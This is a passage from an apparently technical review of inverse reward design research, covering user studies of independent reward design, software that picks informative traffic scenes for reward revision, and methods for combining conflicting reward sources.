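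In a new environment, the robot plans with the posterior mean, which in the example is a penalty of 2.8 for the person and 1.2 for the vase. Ratner and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores the remaining uncertainty and mention risk-averse planning as an alternative. They wanted to make rewards easier to write, whereas the 2017 work was meant to make robots cautious in unfamiliar places.

The independence assumption is convenient but doubtful. People who have just tuned one room will probably start the next from the same slider positions, and someone who underestimates how close the arm comes to a person's head may do so in every room. The product counts these repeated errors as separate evidence. If two rooms each give a probability of 0.9 to a person penalty of 3, their product raises it to 0.99, even if the second proxy only copies the first mistake. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof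 (2021) later studied a related problem, in which multiplying likelihoods from a wrong model produces conflicting distributions.

### The grid study

Participants in the first study designed rewards for a robot that moves in eight directions across a grid of coloured terrain. Ratner and colleagues chose five training environments to reflect the variety engineers look for. Each had a different mix of colours, and none contained every colour, just as a self-driving car doesn't meet every kind of weather and road on one drive.

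Participants set the weights with sliders, seeing one environment at a time in independent design and all five together in joint design. In both cases, the screen showed a target path, which was the best path under a true reward that participants could not see, and they had to find weights that reproduced the path. The researchers then used the true reward to measure regret in 100 randomly generated environments outside the training set.

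Thirty people in the United States took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each used both methods. Independent design took significantly less time (p = 0.04) and led to significantly lower regret (p < 0.01). Participants also answered six questions, such as whether the process was easy, fast or frustrating, and their average rating was higher for independent design (5.49) than for joint design (2.35).

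All participants did independent design first. Ratner and colleagues expected practice to help with whichever method came second, so this order should have put their own method at a slight disadvantage. But the order could also have helped their method, because participants may have been tired by the time they tried the second one, and may have found it especially annoying to face all five rooms at once after just solving them one at a time.

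Independent design could lower regret for two reasons. People write a separate reward for each environment, and the method then applies IRD inference to those rewards. In ordinary joint design, the robot optimizes the single reward as written. To separate the two effects, Ratner and colleagues also tested an "augmented" joint design, which treats the single reward as evidence and plans with the posterior mean. This lowered the regret of joint design, so inference was part of the gain. Independent design still had significantly lower regret (p < 0.001).

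The augmented version scores the joint reward as if the designer had chosen it separately in every environment, so the calculation is the same as for independent design with five copies of one proxy. That calculation depends only on the paths, so a participant whose single reward reproduced all five target paths would get the same posterior, apart from sampling noise, as one who matched them with five different rewards. The remaining difference in regret must therefore come from how well people matched the paths, which they apparently did more often with separate rewards.

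Ratner and colleagues did not test separate rewards without inference, for example by averaging each participant's slider settings. The two-room example suggests averaging can fail, but the studies don't show how often.

### The arm study

The second study used a simulated Jaco, a robot arm with seven joints. Each training environment had a table, a vase and a person, whose positions varied between environments. A planner called TrajOpt computed the arm's movement by starting from a rough path and improving it through numerical optimisation. This task was considerably more complex than a gridworld, because the arm moves through continuous space and a small change in a reward weight can alter the whole path.

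The reward was a weighted sum of four features, based on the distance from the end of the arm to the person's head, the person's torso, the vase and the table. The first three used radial basis functions, which are largest close to the object and fade towards zero further away. Participants set the weights with sliders, ran the simulation to see the arm's path, and tried to bring it close to a target path the simulator displayed.

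Sixty people, again recruited through Mechanical Turk, each used both methods. A pilot had shown strong learning effects, so Ratner and colleagues varied the order of the methods across participants. Independent design again took less time (p < 0.01), led to lower regret and got higher ratings (both p < 0.0001). It also led to lower regret than joint design with IRD inference (p < 0.0001). These results are better evidence than those from the grid because the order no longer favoured either method.

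Across the two studies, independent design took 51.4% less time on average, reduced regret by 69.8% and raised the ease-of-use rating by 84.6%. The rating rose by 134% in the grid study, so if 84.6% is a plain average of the two studies, it rose by only about 36% in the arm study.

### When the advantage shrinks

Ratner and colleagues ran three more studies to find out which properties of the environments make independent design worthwhile. They returned to grids, where they could control those properties. Averaged over this wider range of environments, independent design took 25.7% less time, half the saving in the main studies, and reduced regret by 43.6%.

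One of these studies varied how hard the environments were. To measure difficulty, Ratner and colleagues define the feasible reward set of an environment, which contains every reward that produces the desired path:

F(M, ξ) = {w : d(ξ, ξ_w) ≤ ε}.

Here ξ is the desired path, ξ_w is the best path under w in environment M, d measures the distance between two paths, and ε is the permitted error. On grids, ε was zero, so the paths had to match exactly. A reward that works in all the environments must lie in the intersection of their feasible sets.

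In the two-room example, suppose each of the three penalties has a slider from 0 to 1. A quarter of all slider settings work in the person room, where the person penalty must be more than twice the length penalty, and three quarters work in the vase room, where the vase penalty must be less than twice the length penalty. Only one setting in twelve works in both, because a low length penalty helps in the person room and a high one helps in the vase room. Someone moving the sliders at random would need about five tries on average to find a setting for each room separately, and twelve to find one that works in both.

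If the designer makes no mistakes, which corresponds to a very large β, the posterior is the prior restricted to the intersection of the feasible sets. An independent designer finds one point in each set and the software works out the sets and their intersection, whereas a joint designer has to find the intersection by hand.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already analysed a learner that narrows down a reward by choosing several environments and observing an agent's behaviour in them. More recently, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) intersected the sets of feasible rewards from several imperfect demonstrators. They proved that the joint set never grows as data accumulate and identified exactly when a new demonstrator shrinks it. Ratner and colleagues had no such guarantees,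 but they measured how people cope with sets of environments.

Ratner and colleagues sampled groups of five grids, sorted them by the average size of the feasible sets and the size of their intersection, and picked one group at random for each combination of large and small. Twenty people worked on each group. Participants spent less time on an environment when its feasible set was larger (p < 0.0001). The researchers also expected joint design to be slower when the intersection was small, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.11), and they called it only partial support for their hypothesis. Overall, independent design was faster and had lower regret.

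Its advantage in regret was clear when the individual feasible sets were large, but smaller and not statistically significant when the sets were small. This makes sense, since splitting up a problem helps little if each part is still hard. Each combination was tested on only one group of grids, so some of the differences may be due to peculiarities of those grids.

Environments with small feasible sets also led to lower regret, although they took longer to solve. Solving one of these environments rules out more alternative rewards. In the two-room example, solving the person room eliminates three quarters of the slider settings, while solving the vase room eliminates only one quarter.

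Another study varied how many of the five terrain types appeared in each grid. Independent design did better than joint design with three or four types, and about the same with two or five. With all five, the designer has to balance every weight in every grid, so dividing the work doesn't simplify it. With only two, each grid has a single trade-off, which people find easy under either method. Participants' preference for independent design with three and four types remained significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The reductions in time and regret did not, although more targeted tests supported them.

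This result seems to conflict with the arm study, where independent design still won easily even though every environment contained a table, a vase and a person. The likely explanation is that the features fade with distance, so a vase at the far end of the table has almost no effect on the arm's path. If so, what matters is how many features affect the choice of path, and the number of objects in a room is a poor measure of that.

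The last study used three, seven or nine environments. Independent design led to lower regret and higher ratings at each number, but the time it saved was not significant at any of them. It takes roughly the same effort for each new environment, so the total effort grows with the number of environments, while a joint reward may already work in some of the new ones. Both main studies used five environments, where the time saving was greatest, so the 51.4% saving is closer to a best case than a typical one.

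In the proceedings abstract, Ratner and colleagues wrote that independent design "compares favorably" with joint design, while another version of the paper uses "outperforms". The milder wording fits the sensitivity studies better, because independent design usually improved regret and ease of use, but the time it saved depended on the number and kind of environments.

Writing a separate reward for each of nine environments is tedious, and a set of recorded driving scenes can contain thousands of environments. Ratner and colleagues noted that real projects often have very large training sets and planned to study how to choose a few good environments from them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) later did this for traffic scenes and kept independent design as an option because it is less work for the designer.

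### Matching a path and deciding on one

The target paths made the studies easy to score, but they removed part of the designer's job. Participants always knew what the robot should do and only had to find weights that produced that behavior. An engineer often has to decide how close to a person is too close, and may change their mind after watching the arm move. Ratner and colleagues acknowledged this, explaining that they had shown the paths so that differences in taste would not affect the results. They planned to try the method "in the wild".

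Each target was also the best path under a reward built from the same features as the sliders, so some slider setting was guaranteed to reproduce it exactly. In a real kitchen, the designer may care about something that none of the sliders measures, such as whether the cup is full. No setting will then produce the right behaviour everywhere, and the separate proxies may conflict in ways that no weighted sum of the features can explain. None of the five studies tested this case.

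The participants were online workers using unfamiliar sliders. Professional engineers would know the features better, so joint design might slow them down less. They would also have harder problems, with more weights to set and slower planners. Ratner and colleagues argue that independent design is particularly useful when each round of planning and testing is slow, because it should need fewer rounds. This is plausible, but they measured the benefit only in simulators that showed a new path on request.

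None of the studies used a physical arm. Working with one was feasible at the time, and *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) reports two user studies in which people pushed a physical seven-joint Jaco2 arm to correct it and the software updated its objective. Those participants did not write rewards, so the results do not carry over to independent design. A real arm would also have to estimate the positions of the head, torso and vase from its sensors, and errors would affect both the path and the inference. Later in 2018, Ratner's *Cost Function Design for Planning in Robotic Systems*, presented at a NASA workshop, proposed the same framework for robots that face varied terrain and weather, but reported no experiment.

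The 100 test grids also contained only terrain the designers had already seen, so they tested how well the inferred trade-offs carried over to new layouts. Independent design would probably do badly in Lavaland, because the robot plans with the mean weight of each feature. With a uniform prior on weights from 0 to 1, that mean is 0.5 for any feature that never appeared in training, whether it stands for lava or a harmless rug.

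## Showing designers traffic scenes where their reward may fail (2020–2021)

Writing a separate reward for each environment is easier than balancing many environments at once, but someone still has to decide which environments to use. A self-driving project may have hundreds of thousands of recorded or simulated traffic scenes, and the designer would learn nothing new from most of them. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan use software to find scenes that would reveal a lot about what the designer wants. The designer is shown one of these scenes and asked to revise the reward. The current reward often makes the car drive badly in such scenes. They tested the method on a simulated highway, first with simulated designers and then with 14 roboticists.

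### Write, fail, revise

An engineer who designs a reward for a self-driving car typically picks a few representative scenes, writes a proxy reward that produces good driving in all of them, and then tests the car elsewhere. Sooner or later the car drives badly in a new scene, sometimes only once it is on public roads. The engineer adds that scene to the set, revises the reward and continues testing. *Assistive Robust Reward Design*, a workshop talk by Dragan and He (2020), presented this process as a series of releases, from reward version 1.0 to 4.0. Its two examples of failure were a car that braked hard and stopped, and a car that crashed.

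Ordinarily, each version of the reward replaces the last, and the planner treats the current one as the true reward. He and Dragan keep every version as evidence about the true reward, as in IRD. The 2017 work used such evidence to make a robot cautious in unfamiliar places after deployment. He and Dragan use it during development so that the designer sees the failures earlier.

They formalise the loop as a Markov decision process one level above the driving. Its state consists of the set of scenes the designer has worked on, which is visible to the software, and the true reward, which is hidden and fixed. At each step, the software proposes a scene, adds it to the set, and observes the designer's revised proxy reward. The objective is to maximise the true reward the car earns after deployment, when it plans with the posterior inferred from all the proxies.

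The software cannot optimise this objective directly because nobody knows the deployment scenes in advance. He and Dragan replace it with a simpler objective, reducing uncertainty about the true reward. If the software identified the true reward exactly, the car would have no regret in any scene. This goal is stricter than necessary, since a car can drive perfectly without knowing weights that never affect its route.

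To cover several scenes, the designer model adds up their true rewards:

P(p | w, M₁, …, M_n) ∝ exp(β × Σ w·φ(ξᵢ)).

Here ξᵢ is the best path under proxy p in scene Mᵢ. In joint mode, each revised proxy has to work in every scene so far, so the sum includes all of them. In independent mode, the designer writes a reward for the newest scene only, so the sum has one term.

The joint version counts some evidence repeatedly because it treats each revision as independent of the earlier ones and multiplies the old posterior by a factor that covers the whole set of scenes. By the tenth proxy, the first scene has been counted ten times, even if the designer never changed the car's behaviour there. The posterior may therefore become too confident about what was learned from the early scenes.

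### How the software picks a scene

The software uses particle filtering, which represents the posterior by a set of candidate reward vectors, or "particles", in this case 500. When the designer supplies a proxy, the software weights each candidate by the probability the designer model assigns to that proxy if the candidate is the true reward. It then draws a new set of 500 from the current ones in proportion to their weights. Candidates that explain the proxy well are likely to appear several times, and the others tend to disappear.

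Next, the software draws 64 scenes at random from the development set. For each scene, it estimates the information gain, the same measure that Active IRD used to choose among rewards. It treats one candidate reward as the true one, predicts the designer's answer in that scene, updates the posterior and measures the remaining uncertainty. It averages the result over the candidates and proposes the scene with the largest expected fall in uncertainty.

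Suppose a car is about to change lanes and can either pull in ahead of another car or wait. Each second of waiting lowers the reward by 1. Each unit of closeness to the other car lowers it by either 2 or 6, and the two values are equally likely. Half of the reward functions the designer could write lead the car to pull in, the other half lead it to wait, and β = 1.

| Scene | Closeness if it pulls in | Delay if it waits | Scores at penalty 2 (pull in, wait) | Scores at penalty 6 (pull in, wait) | Information gain |
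|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0 | 4 s | 0, −4 | 0, −4 | 0 bits |
| Crowded road | 3 | 2 s | −6, −2 | −18, −2 | 0.01 bits |
| Moderate gap | 1 | 4 s | −2, −4 | −6, −4 | 0.47 bits |

Under either penalty, the car should pull in on the empty road and wait on the crowded one, so the designer's answer for those roads reveals almost nothing. In the moderate gap, the right choice depends on the penalty. A designer who looked for the hardest traffic would choose the crowded road and learn very little.

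He and Dragan make several approximations to keep the calculation manageable. For example, the software chooses each scene as if it were the last, so it can miss a pair of scenes that are informative only together.

The software also simplifies its prediction of the designer's answer. A full calculation would average over all the proxies that a fallible designer might write. For each candidate true reward, the software instead predicts that the designer's next proxy will be exactly that candidate. He and Dragan found that this worked well in practice. In the example, the shortcut leaves the gain from the moderate gap at 0.47 bits and reduces the crowded road's small gain almost to zero, because that gain came from the designer's possible mistakes, which the shortcut ignores.

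He and Dragan also change how the normalising constant is estimated. The 2017 method added a term for the candidate's own best behaviour, which required a new plan for every candidate. He and Dragan instead use the behaviour that the observed proxy produced, which the software has already computed. The estimated probability of the proxy still cannot exceed one. But, as in Ratner and colleagues' version, the constant can come out too small if a candidate's best behaviour is missing from the sample, which makes that candidate look more probable than it should.

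Even with these approximations, each proposal requires solving 32,000 planning problems (500 rewards in each of 64 scenes), which took about four minutes on a cloud server. The 64 scenes are also a tiny fraction of the development set. If one scene in 1,000 would expose a particular failure, a batch of 64 has about a 6% chance of containing one, and nine batches have about a 44% chance. He and Dragan suggested constructing scenes by continuous optimisation instead of sampling them.

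### The highway

The car in the experiments has to merge into the leftmost lane of a three-lane highway, which also has two traffic cones and two other cars that drive straight at constant speed. He and Dragan model the car as a point with a position, a heading θ and a speed v. Its position changes at the rates v cos θ and v sin θ, the steering input sets how fast the heading changes, and the speed changes by the acceleration minus a friction term proportional to v. The model simplifies real steering, since a stationary car could turn on the spot. Each drive lasts ten time steps.

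The reward is a weighted sum of six features, all written by hand:

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Speed | Squared difference from a goal speed |
| Control | Squared size of the steering and acceleration inputs |
| Lane | A bell curve that peaks at the centre of the target lane |
| Car | Bell curves centred on the other cars, with a negative sign |
| Obstacle | Bell curves centred on the cones, with a negative sign |
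| Fence | How far the car is outside the edges of the road |

The features are differentiable, so the planner can calculate how a small change in steering or acceleration would alter the reward, and use this to improve the path step by step. In a 2020 workshop version of the paper, He and Dragan used only 11 features, which they said were already hard to balance by hand.

Scenes differ only in where the other cars and the cones start. He and Dragan discarded scenes that began with a collision involving the autonomous car, but kept those in which another car later drives into a cone. After rounding the positions to a grid, they had 274,000 development scenes and 91,000 deployment scenes. In the deployment scenes, the other cars start within a narrower sideways range centred on the autonomous car, so traffic is denser.

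They also defined a simple measure of difficulty, the sum of the inverse distances to each car and cone. This gave them a natural baseline for their method, because an engineer might reasonably test the most crowded scenes first.

### Simulated designers

In the first study, He and Dragan fixed a true reward and simulated the designer with a program. Three methods started from the same scene and each proposed nine more. One chose scenes by information gain, one chose the most difficult scenes, and one chose at random. The main text mentions six random starting scenes, while the appendix mentions five random seeds.

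After each round, they tested the average reward under the posterior in 500 deployment scenes. Some scenes offer much more reward than others, so they divided the regret by the range of rewards available in the scene:

relative regret = (r_best − r) / (r_best − r_worst).

Regret ranges from 0 for a car that drives as well as possible to 1 for one that drives as badly as possible. Choosing scenes by information gain led to lower regret than either alternative, in both joint and independent mode (p < 0.05). It also did better than planning with the designer's latest proxy as written. The size of the improvement appears only in charts.

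He and Dragan also checked whether the chosen scenes exposed mistakes. They drew rewards from the posterior and divided the rewards' regret in the next proposed scene by their average regret in deployment. This ratio was highest for scenes chosen by information gain. That is somewhat expected, because the method looks for scenes in which rewards from the posterior lead to different paths, and most of them will then usually lead to a path that is worse than the best one.

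The simulated designer was far less reliable than the software's β of 1 implied, because the program that played the designer set β to 0.1 divided by the number of scenes. If two behaviours in a single scene differ by 2 in true reward, this designer picks the better one with a probability of 0.55, whereas a β of 1 gives 0.88. With ten scenes, the designer's β falls to 0.01.

He and Dragan say they divided by the number of scenes because the simulated designer's proxy otherwise approached the true reward quickly. In one way this makes their result more impressive, since the method succeeded even though its designer model was badly wrong. But it also means they kept the designer unreliable so that there would still be mistakes to correct. Under the original designer model, a person who writes one reward for several varied scenes soon gets it nearly right, which leaves less for scene selection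 to improve. The simulation does not show which model is closer to real engineers.

### Fourteen roboticists

The second study replaced the program with 14 robotics experts from the authors' institution. In the workshop version, He and Dragan had answered the queries themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. Using experts made for a better test, though they probably shared more background with the authors than engineers at a car company would.

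Each expert had ten minutes to get used to the features and then designed rewards over a video call. There were four rounds for each of the three methods, with three random seeds, and He and Dragan varied the order of the methods. They report "a total of 36 individual reward designs". This is probably the number per expert, since four rounds, three methods and three seeds multiply to 36, which would make 504 designs in all. It cannot be the total for the group if everyone took part fully, because fourteen people completing only one series of four rounds each would have produced 56.

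The experts had their own ideas of good driving, so there was no known true reward against which to measure regret. He and Dragan instead wrote seven tests for bad behaviour: driving too fast, driving too slowly, accelerating or steering uncomfortably hard, hitting a car, hitting an obstacle, leaving the road and entering the wrong lane. They applied these tests, which the planner never used, at each time step and added up the violations.

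Rewards designed with information-chosen scenes led to the fewest violations on average in the deployment scenes, but He and Dragan give no p-value for this comparison. The violation count is also a crude measure of driving quality, because a moment of speeding counts the same as a moment of collision, and a car that spends five steps in the wrong lane adds five violations.

The experts also watched how the car drove in each proposed scene under their current reward and rated its behaviour on seven-point scales. They judged the driving worse in scenes chosen by information gain than in those chosen for difficulty. The difficult scenes were crowded but repetitive, and the car usually handled them, probably because earlier revisions of the reward had already dealt with heavy traffic. The scenes chosen by information gain sometimes had fairly empty roads, including one where the autonomous car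 crashed with only two other cars present.

### Near misses and tests for violations

The software searched for informative scenes, where plausible rewards lead to different behaviour, rather than for failures directly. It found failures because the designer's current reward can match only some of the plausible rewards in such a scene. In the example's moderate gap, a designer whose proxy has a closeness penalty of 2 will see the car pull in, but there is an even chance that the true penalty is 6 and the car should have waited.

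Informative scenes and failures don't always coincide. Suppose the current proxy leads to driving that scores poorly under every reward in the posterior. The designer's correction would then provide no information, so the software would have no basis for proposing the scene. This does no harm if the car plans with the posterior, which already contains the correction. But an engineer who deploys the latest proxy as written would never have seen the problem.

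Searching directly for scenes in which the car breaks a rule would be simpler. Earlier work on adaptive stress testing did this, and He and Dragan describe it as common in industry. They argue that it is too narrow, because a list of rules leaves out some bad behaviour, such as tailgating, and forbids some behaviour that is occasionally right, such as braking hard on seeing an accident. As evidence, they show some of the scenes that the experts considered the clearest edge cases. The car passes all seven tests in each of these scenes, but only narrowly avoids a collision in three of them.

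The point about missing rules is convincing, and a more recent study of simulated humanoid robots supports it by showing that a fixed test can give a high score to behaviour nobody wanted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined rewards written by language models. Nine of 67 trained robots scored above 75% on the benchmark's own measure, but human raters judged the movements of all nine to be unnatural.

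But He and Dragan did not include a search for violations among their baselines, so the near misses do not show that such a search would have worked worse overall. It would have been the most useful comparison, especially since they used violations to score the expert study. An engineer could also catch many near misses by increasing the minimum distance in the collision test, although the test would then also flag some acceptable manoeuvres.

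Like the earlier methods, this one depends on hand-written features, so it cannot learn about anything those features don't capture, such as whether the car signals before merging. It can detect that the car drives too close to others, since one of its six features measures closeness.

A better argument for information gain is that it avoids scenes no reward can fix. If the autonomous car cannot avoid being hit by another car, a search for violations will keep returning that scene, though the designer can learn nothing from it. Its information gain is close to zero because all rewards lead to much the same outcome. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) makes a similar point about choosing environments by regret, which is also close to zero in a hopeless situation because it compares a plan with the best one available.

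The two kinds of search could work together. Rules work well for finding failures that engineers already know how to describe, and they require no model of the designer. Searching by information gain can also find trade-offs that nobody has written a rule for.

### What the highway leaves out

Both studies used a single merging task, and its most serious simplification is probably how the other cars behave. He and Dragan took their driving environment from Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues' *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), which modelled how drivers respond to the autonomous car. There, the car could back up slightly at an intersection to get a human driver to go first. Merging also depends on these responses, since a driver in the next lane may slow down to make room or speed up to close the gap.

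Because the simulated cars never react, the software may propose the wrong scenes. A merge that ends in a crash in the simulator might be harmless in real traffic because the driver behind would brake. A designer who corrects the reward for this scene could make the car too timid. The simulator also contains no scenes in which an aggressive merge startles another driver into swerving.

The deployment scenes also closely resembled the development scenes, with the same road, the same kinds of objects and a narrower range of starting positions. The results therefore show that a few well-chosen scenes can prepare a car for denser versions of familiar traffic. He and Dragan say that their method works best when the development set includes everything the car could meet after deployment, and warn of unanticipated failures otherwise. This is a large assumption for a method derived from IRD, which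 was meant to handle situations the designer had not foreseen. If the scene generator contains only cars and cones, the software cannot propose a scene with a pedestrian or an icy road.

Designers can add a missing feature, and the software then recomputes the posterior from all the earlier proxies with the extra weight included. He and Dragan describe this procedure but report no test of it. It also relies on the designer to notice the omission, which is easier if the proposed scenes happen to reveal it.

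### Later work on choosing environments

He and Dragan's paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2021 Conference on Robot Learning. Neither the paper nor its page in the proceedings links to any code, and nobody appears to have published a replication. Some later papers cite it, including *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (2023), which is about the robustness of assistive robots. Researchers made more use of the idea of choosing environments than of the idea of asking designers to revise the reward.

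Kleine Buening and colleagues discuss He and Dragan's method, but in their own, an expert demonstrates the task instead of writing a reward. Their software chooses the environment for each demonstration. In one of their examples, the expert walks through a maze to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. Repeating the same maze would reveal only the nearest goal. By changing the maze between demonstrations, the software located all three goals and most of the lava. The researchers also tested a version of the method on continuous mazes and simulated robots.

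They also choose environments by a different measure. For each environment, the software finds the behaviour with the lowest expected regret under the posterior, and then it picks the environment where this lowest expected regret is highest. Like Lindner and colleagues before them, they object to measures based on uncertainty alone because some of what the software learns may never affect good behaviour.

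Regret also better reflects how serious a mistake would be. Suppose choosing wrongly in the lane-changing example reduces the reward by 10 in one scene and 100 in another. The designer's answer in either scene would almost certainly reveal the closeness penalty, so both provide nearly one bit of information. The expected regret is 5 in the first scene and 50 in the second. An engineer with time for only one scene would presumably want to see the second, but information gain barely distinguishes them.

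*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) returns to information gain, in a form tied more closely to performance. Its method also learns from demonstrations, and it scores an environment highly when good behaviour there depends on aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain. Villin and colleagues prove that, once there is enough data, the regret in an environment is at most this score multiplied by a factor that grows only slowly with the number of rounds. The score falls as demonstrations accumulate, and the worst regret across the available environments falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds, however many environments there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

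He and Dragan had named the lack of formal guarantees as a limitation of their work. The new guarantees do not apply directly to their method, because they cover demonstrations by an expert of known reliability, in environments with a finite number of states and a known set of linear features. If the assumed reliability is wrong, the guarantees still hold, but with an added error that depends on how far the expert falls short of the best behaviour. Villin and colleagues also begin by cycling through all the environments, because early estimates of the reward are too poor to show which ones are informative, while He and Dragan's software relies on its estimates from the first proposal onwards.

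Other researchers have automated the loop of writing, testing and revising rewards without drawing on this line of work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* implements 14 published methods, most of which use language models to write the rewards, and cites neither He and Dragan's paper nor *Inverse Reward Design*. These methods mainly search for rewards that score well on a given task, whereas He and Dragan's software searches for scenes that would show a designer what is wrong with the current reward.

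## Wider theory and partial scaling (2020–2023)

Inverse reward design combines a model of how designers choose rewards, a posterior over true rewards and a cautious planner. The highway study added a way to choose environments. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers mostly developed these parts separately. Some turned the designer model into a more general theory. Others applied cautious planning and the choice of environments to robots that move continuously, but these robots learned from demonstrations or preferences rather than from a hand-written reward.

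### Writing a reward as one kind of choice

A person who writes a reward function, picks the better of two videos or switches a robot off is choosing among options, and each choice is evidence of what the person wants. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe all of these with one formula. To apply it, an engineer has to specify the set of options and a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to robot behaviour. The probability that a person with true reward r chooses option c is

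P(c | r) = exp(β × E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β × E[r(ψ(c′))]).

The term E[r(ψ(c))] is the expected true reward of the behaviour that c leads to, and the sum runs over every option c′. When someone compares two trajectories, the options are those trajectories. In IRD, the options are the proxy rewards the designer could have written, and ψ maps each proxy to the behaviour it produces in training. If rewards are also linear in features, the formula is the designer model from *Inverse Reward Design*, and the sum is its normalising constant.

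Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using exponentials. Suppose a person settles for options that are good enough, so their choices fall short of the best by some amount ε on average. Assuming nothing else about the person leads to the distribution above, and a smaller ε means a larger β. For example, with a β of 2.2, someone choosing between two options whose rewards differ by 1 loses 0.1 on average.

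People often choose from options that nobody has listed, so software that learns from their choices has to guess the options and may guess wrong. Suppose a robot is about to cross a clean rug and its owner switches it off. Stopping is worth 0 to the owner, crossing is worth −4, and β = 1. A detour around the rug is worth either +3 or −1, with equal probability. If the owner could only switch the robot off or do nothing, the probability of switching it off is 0.98 in both cases, so the robot learns nothing about the detour. If the owner could also have pushed the robot onto the detour, the probability of switching it off is 0.05 if the detour is worth +3 and 0.72 if it is worth −1. The probability that the owner doesn't want the detour then rises from 50% to 94%. IRD has the same difficulty, because the software has to assume which rewards the designer considered.

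The formula also makes it easy to combine evidence. If the choices are independent given the true reward, the software multiplies their probabilities, as Ratner and colleagues did for separate proxies. Jeon and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated robot arm that must trade off efficient movement against distance from a person and from a table. They spread 1,371 candidate weight vectors evenly over the possible trade-offs and assumed that the designer makes no mistakes. Under that assumption, the chosen proxy rules out every reward under which another proxy would have done better in training, and no normalising constant is needed.

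In the example, the designer gives the three features equal weights, and the arm moves correctly in two training environments. Many candidate rewards remain, and some lead the arm too close to the person in two test environments. The designer then improves one of the robot's trajectories and compares two others. All the remaining rewards produce the right path in all four environments. This is one of the few cases of inferring rewards from a written proxy for a robot with continuous movement. But it is an illustration in which the designer's answers are derived from a known true reward, and a single mistake by the designer could permanently eliminate the true reward.

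The effect of such mistakes depends on their form. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that small, carefully constructed biases in a person's behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also showed that, under conditions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Under those conditions, better models of designers would reliably improve the inferences.

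### When two rewards conflict

Multiplying probabilities can go badly wrong if one of the models is mistaken. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Software that learns from language confidently infers that she prefers toast, while software that learns from behaviour confidently infers that she prefers cake, so at least one of them is wrong.

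Suppose there is also a third possibility, that Alice really wants pasta, and that all three are equally likely beforehand.

| What Alice wants | Probability of what she said | Probability of what she did | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.32 |
| Cake | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 | 0.32 |
| Pasta | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.36 |

Pasta comes out as the most probable, although both sources count strongly against it. Each source nearly rules out the other's most probable option, so the result depends on tiny probabilities that neither model is likely to estimate accurately.

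Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose an alternative, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), which starts from two conflicting rewards and looks for rewards that lead to behaviour in between. MIRD draws a number b between 0 and 1 and simulates a set of trajectories, each of which follows the first reward with probability b and the second otherwise. It then treats the whole set as demonstrations by one expert and uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explains them. Repeating this with new values of b gives a distribution over rewards. The 2017 work had similarly treated the behaviour produced by one proxy as a set of demonstrations.

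Every reward in the MIRD distribution leads to average feature totals that lie between those of the two inputs. A robot that plans with any of these rewards therefore does no worse than it would with the worse of the two inputs. This guarantee holds only in the environment where the software simulated the trajectories, and it doesn't help if both inputs are bad.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also set out four properties that a combined distribution should have. It should include rewards that take some weights from one input and some from the other, since the errors may affect different features in each. It should include intermediate trade-offs. For example, if one input makes an assistant book a nine-hour flight for $1 and the other a one-hour flight for $9, the distribution should also contain rewards that favour five hours for $2 or two hours for $6. Where both inputs lead to the same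 behaviour, the distribution should lead to it too. Finally, the distribution should produce each input's behaviour about equally often.

The third property has strong, medium and weak versions. The strong version applies to each feature on which the inputs' behaviour agrees. The medium version applies only if their behaviour agrees on every feature, and the weak version applies only if, in addition, every mixture of the inputs' weights leads to that same behaviour.

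| Method | Mixed weights | Intermediate trade-offs | Agrees where inputs agree | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRD | No | No | Strong | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |
| Adding the two rewards | No | No | Medium | No |
| Normal distribution around their average | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Equal probability for each mixture of weights | Yes | No | Weak | Yes |

MIRD-IF is a variant that simulates behaviour under every combination of the two inputs' feature weights. The number of combinations doubles with each feature on which the inputs differ, so five such features give 32 combinations and twenty give about a million.

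The tests took place in a small gridworld kitchen, where a robot can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. No step can be undone. The planner weighs expected reward against the loss of future options, so the robot can wait for more information before acting. In one test, the first input gave cake a weight of 3, the second gave toast a weight of 3, and both gave pasta a weight of 1. With MIRD, the robot made dough, because cake and toast both require it. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone, because the weights of 3 might both be mistakes, in which case Alice would want pasta. Each choice is right under its method's assumption, but the test does not establish which assumption fits real designers.

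In another test, one input rewarded only toast, and the other gave a smaller weight to cake alone. The robot should have made dough and then stopped. Both versions of MIRD were better than the alternatives at preventing the larger weight from determining what the robot did, but the robot sometimes did nothing, because the inverse reinforcement learning step had given dough a negative reward.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues wrote most of these rewards themselves, and no designer took part. They also explained that the method would be hard to scale because each sample from the distribution requires a complete run of inverse reinforcement learning, which could take too much computation to be practical in a realistic environment.

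### Cautious policies for continuous movement

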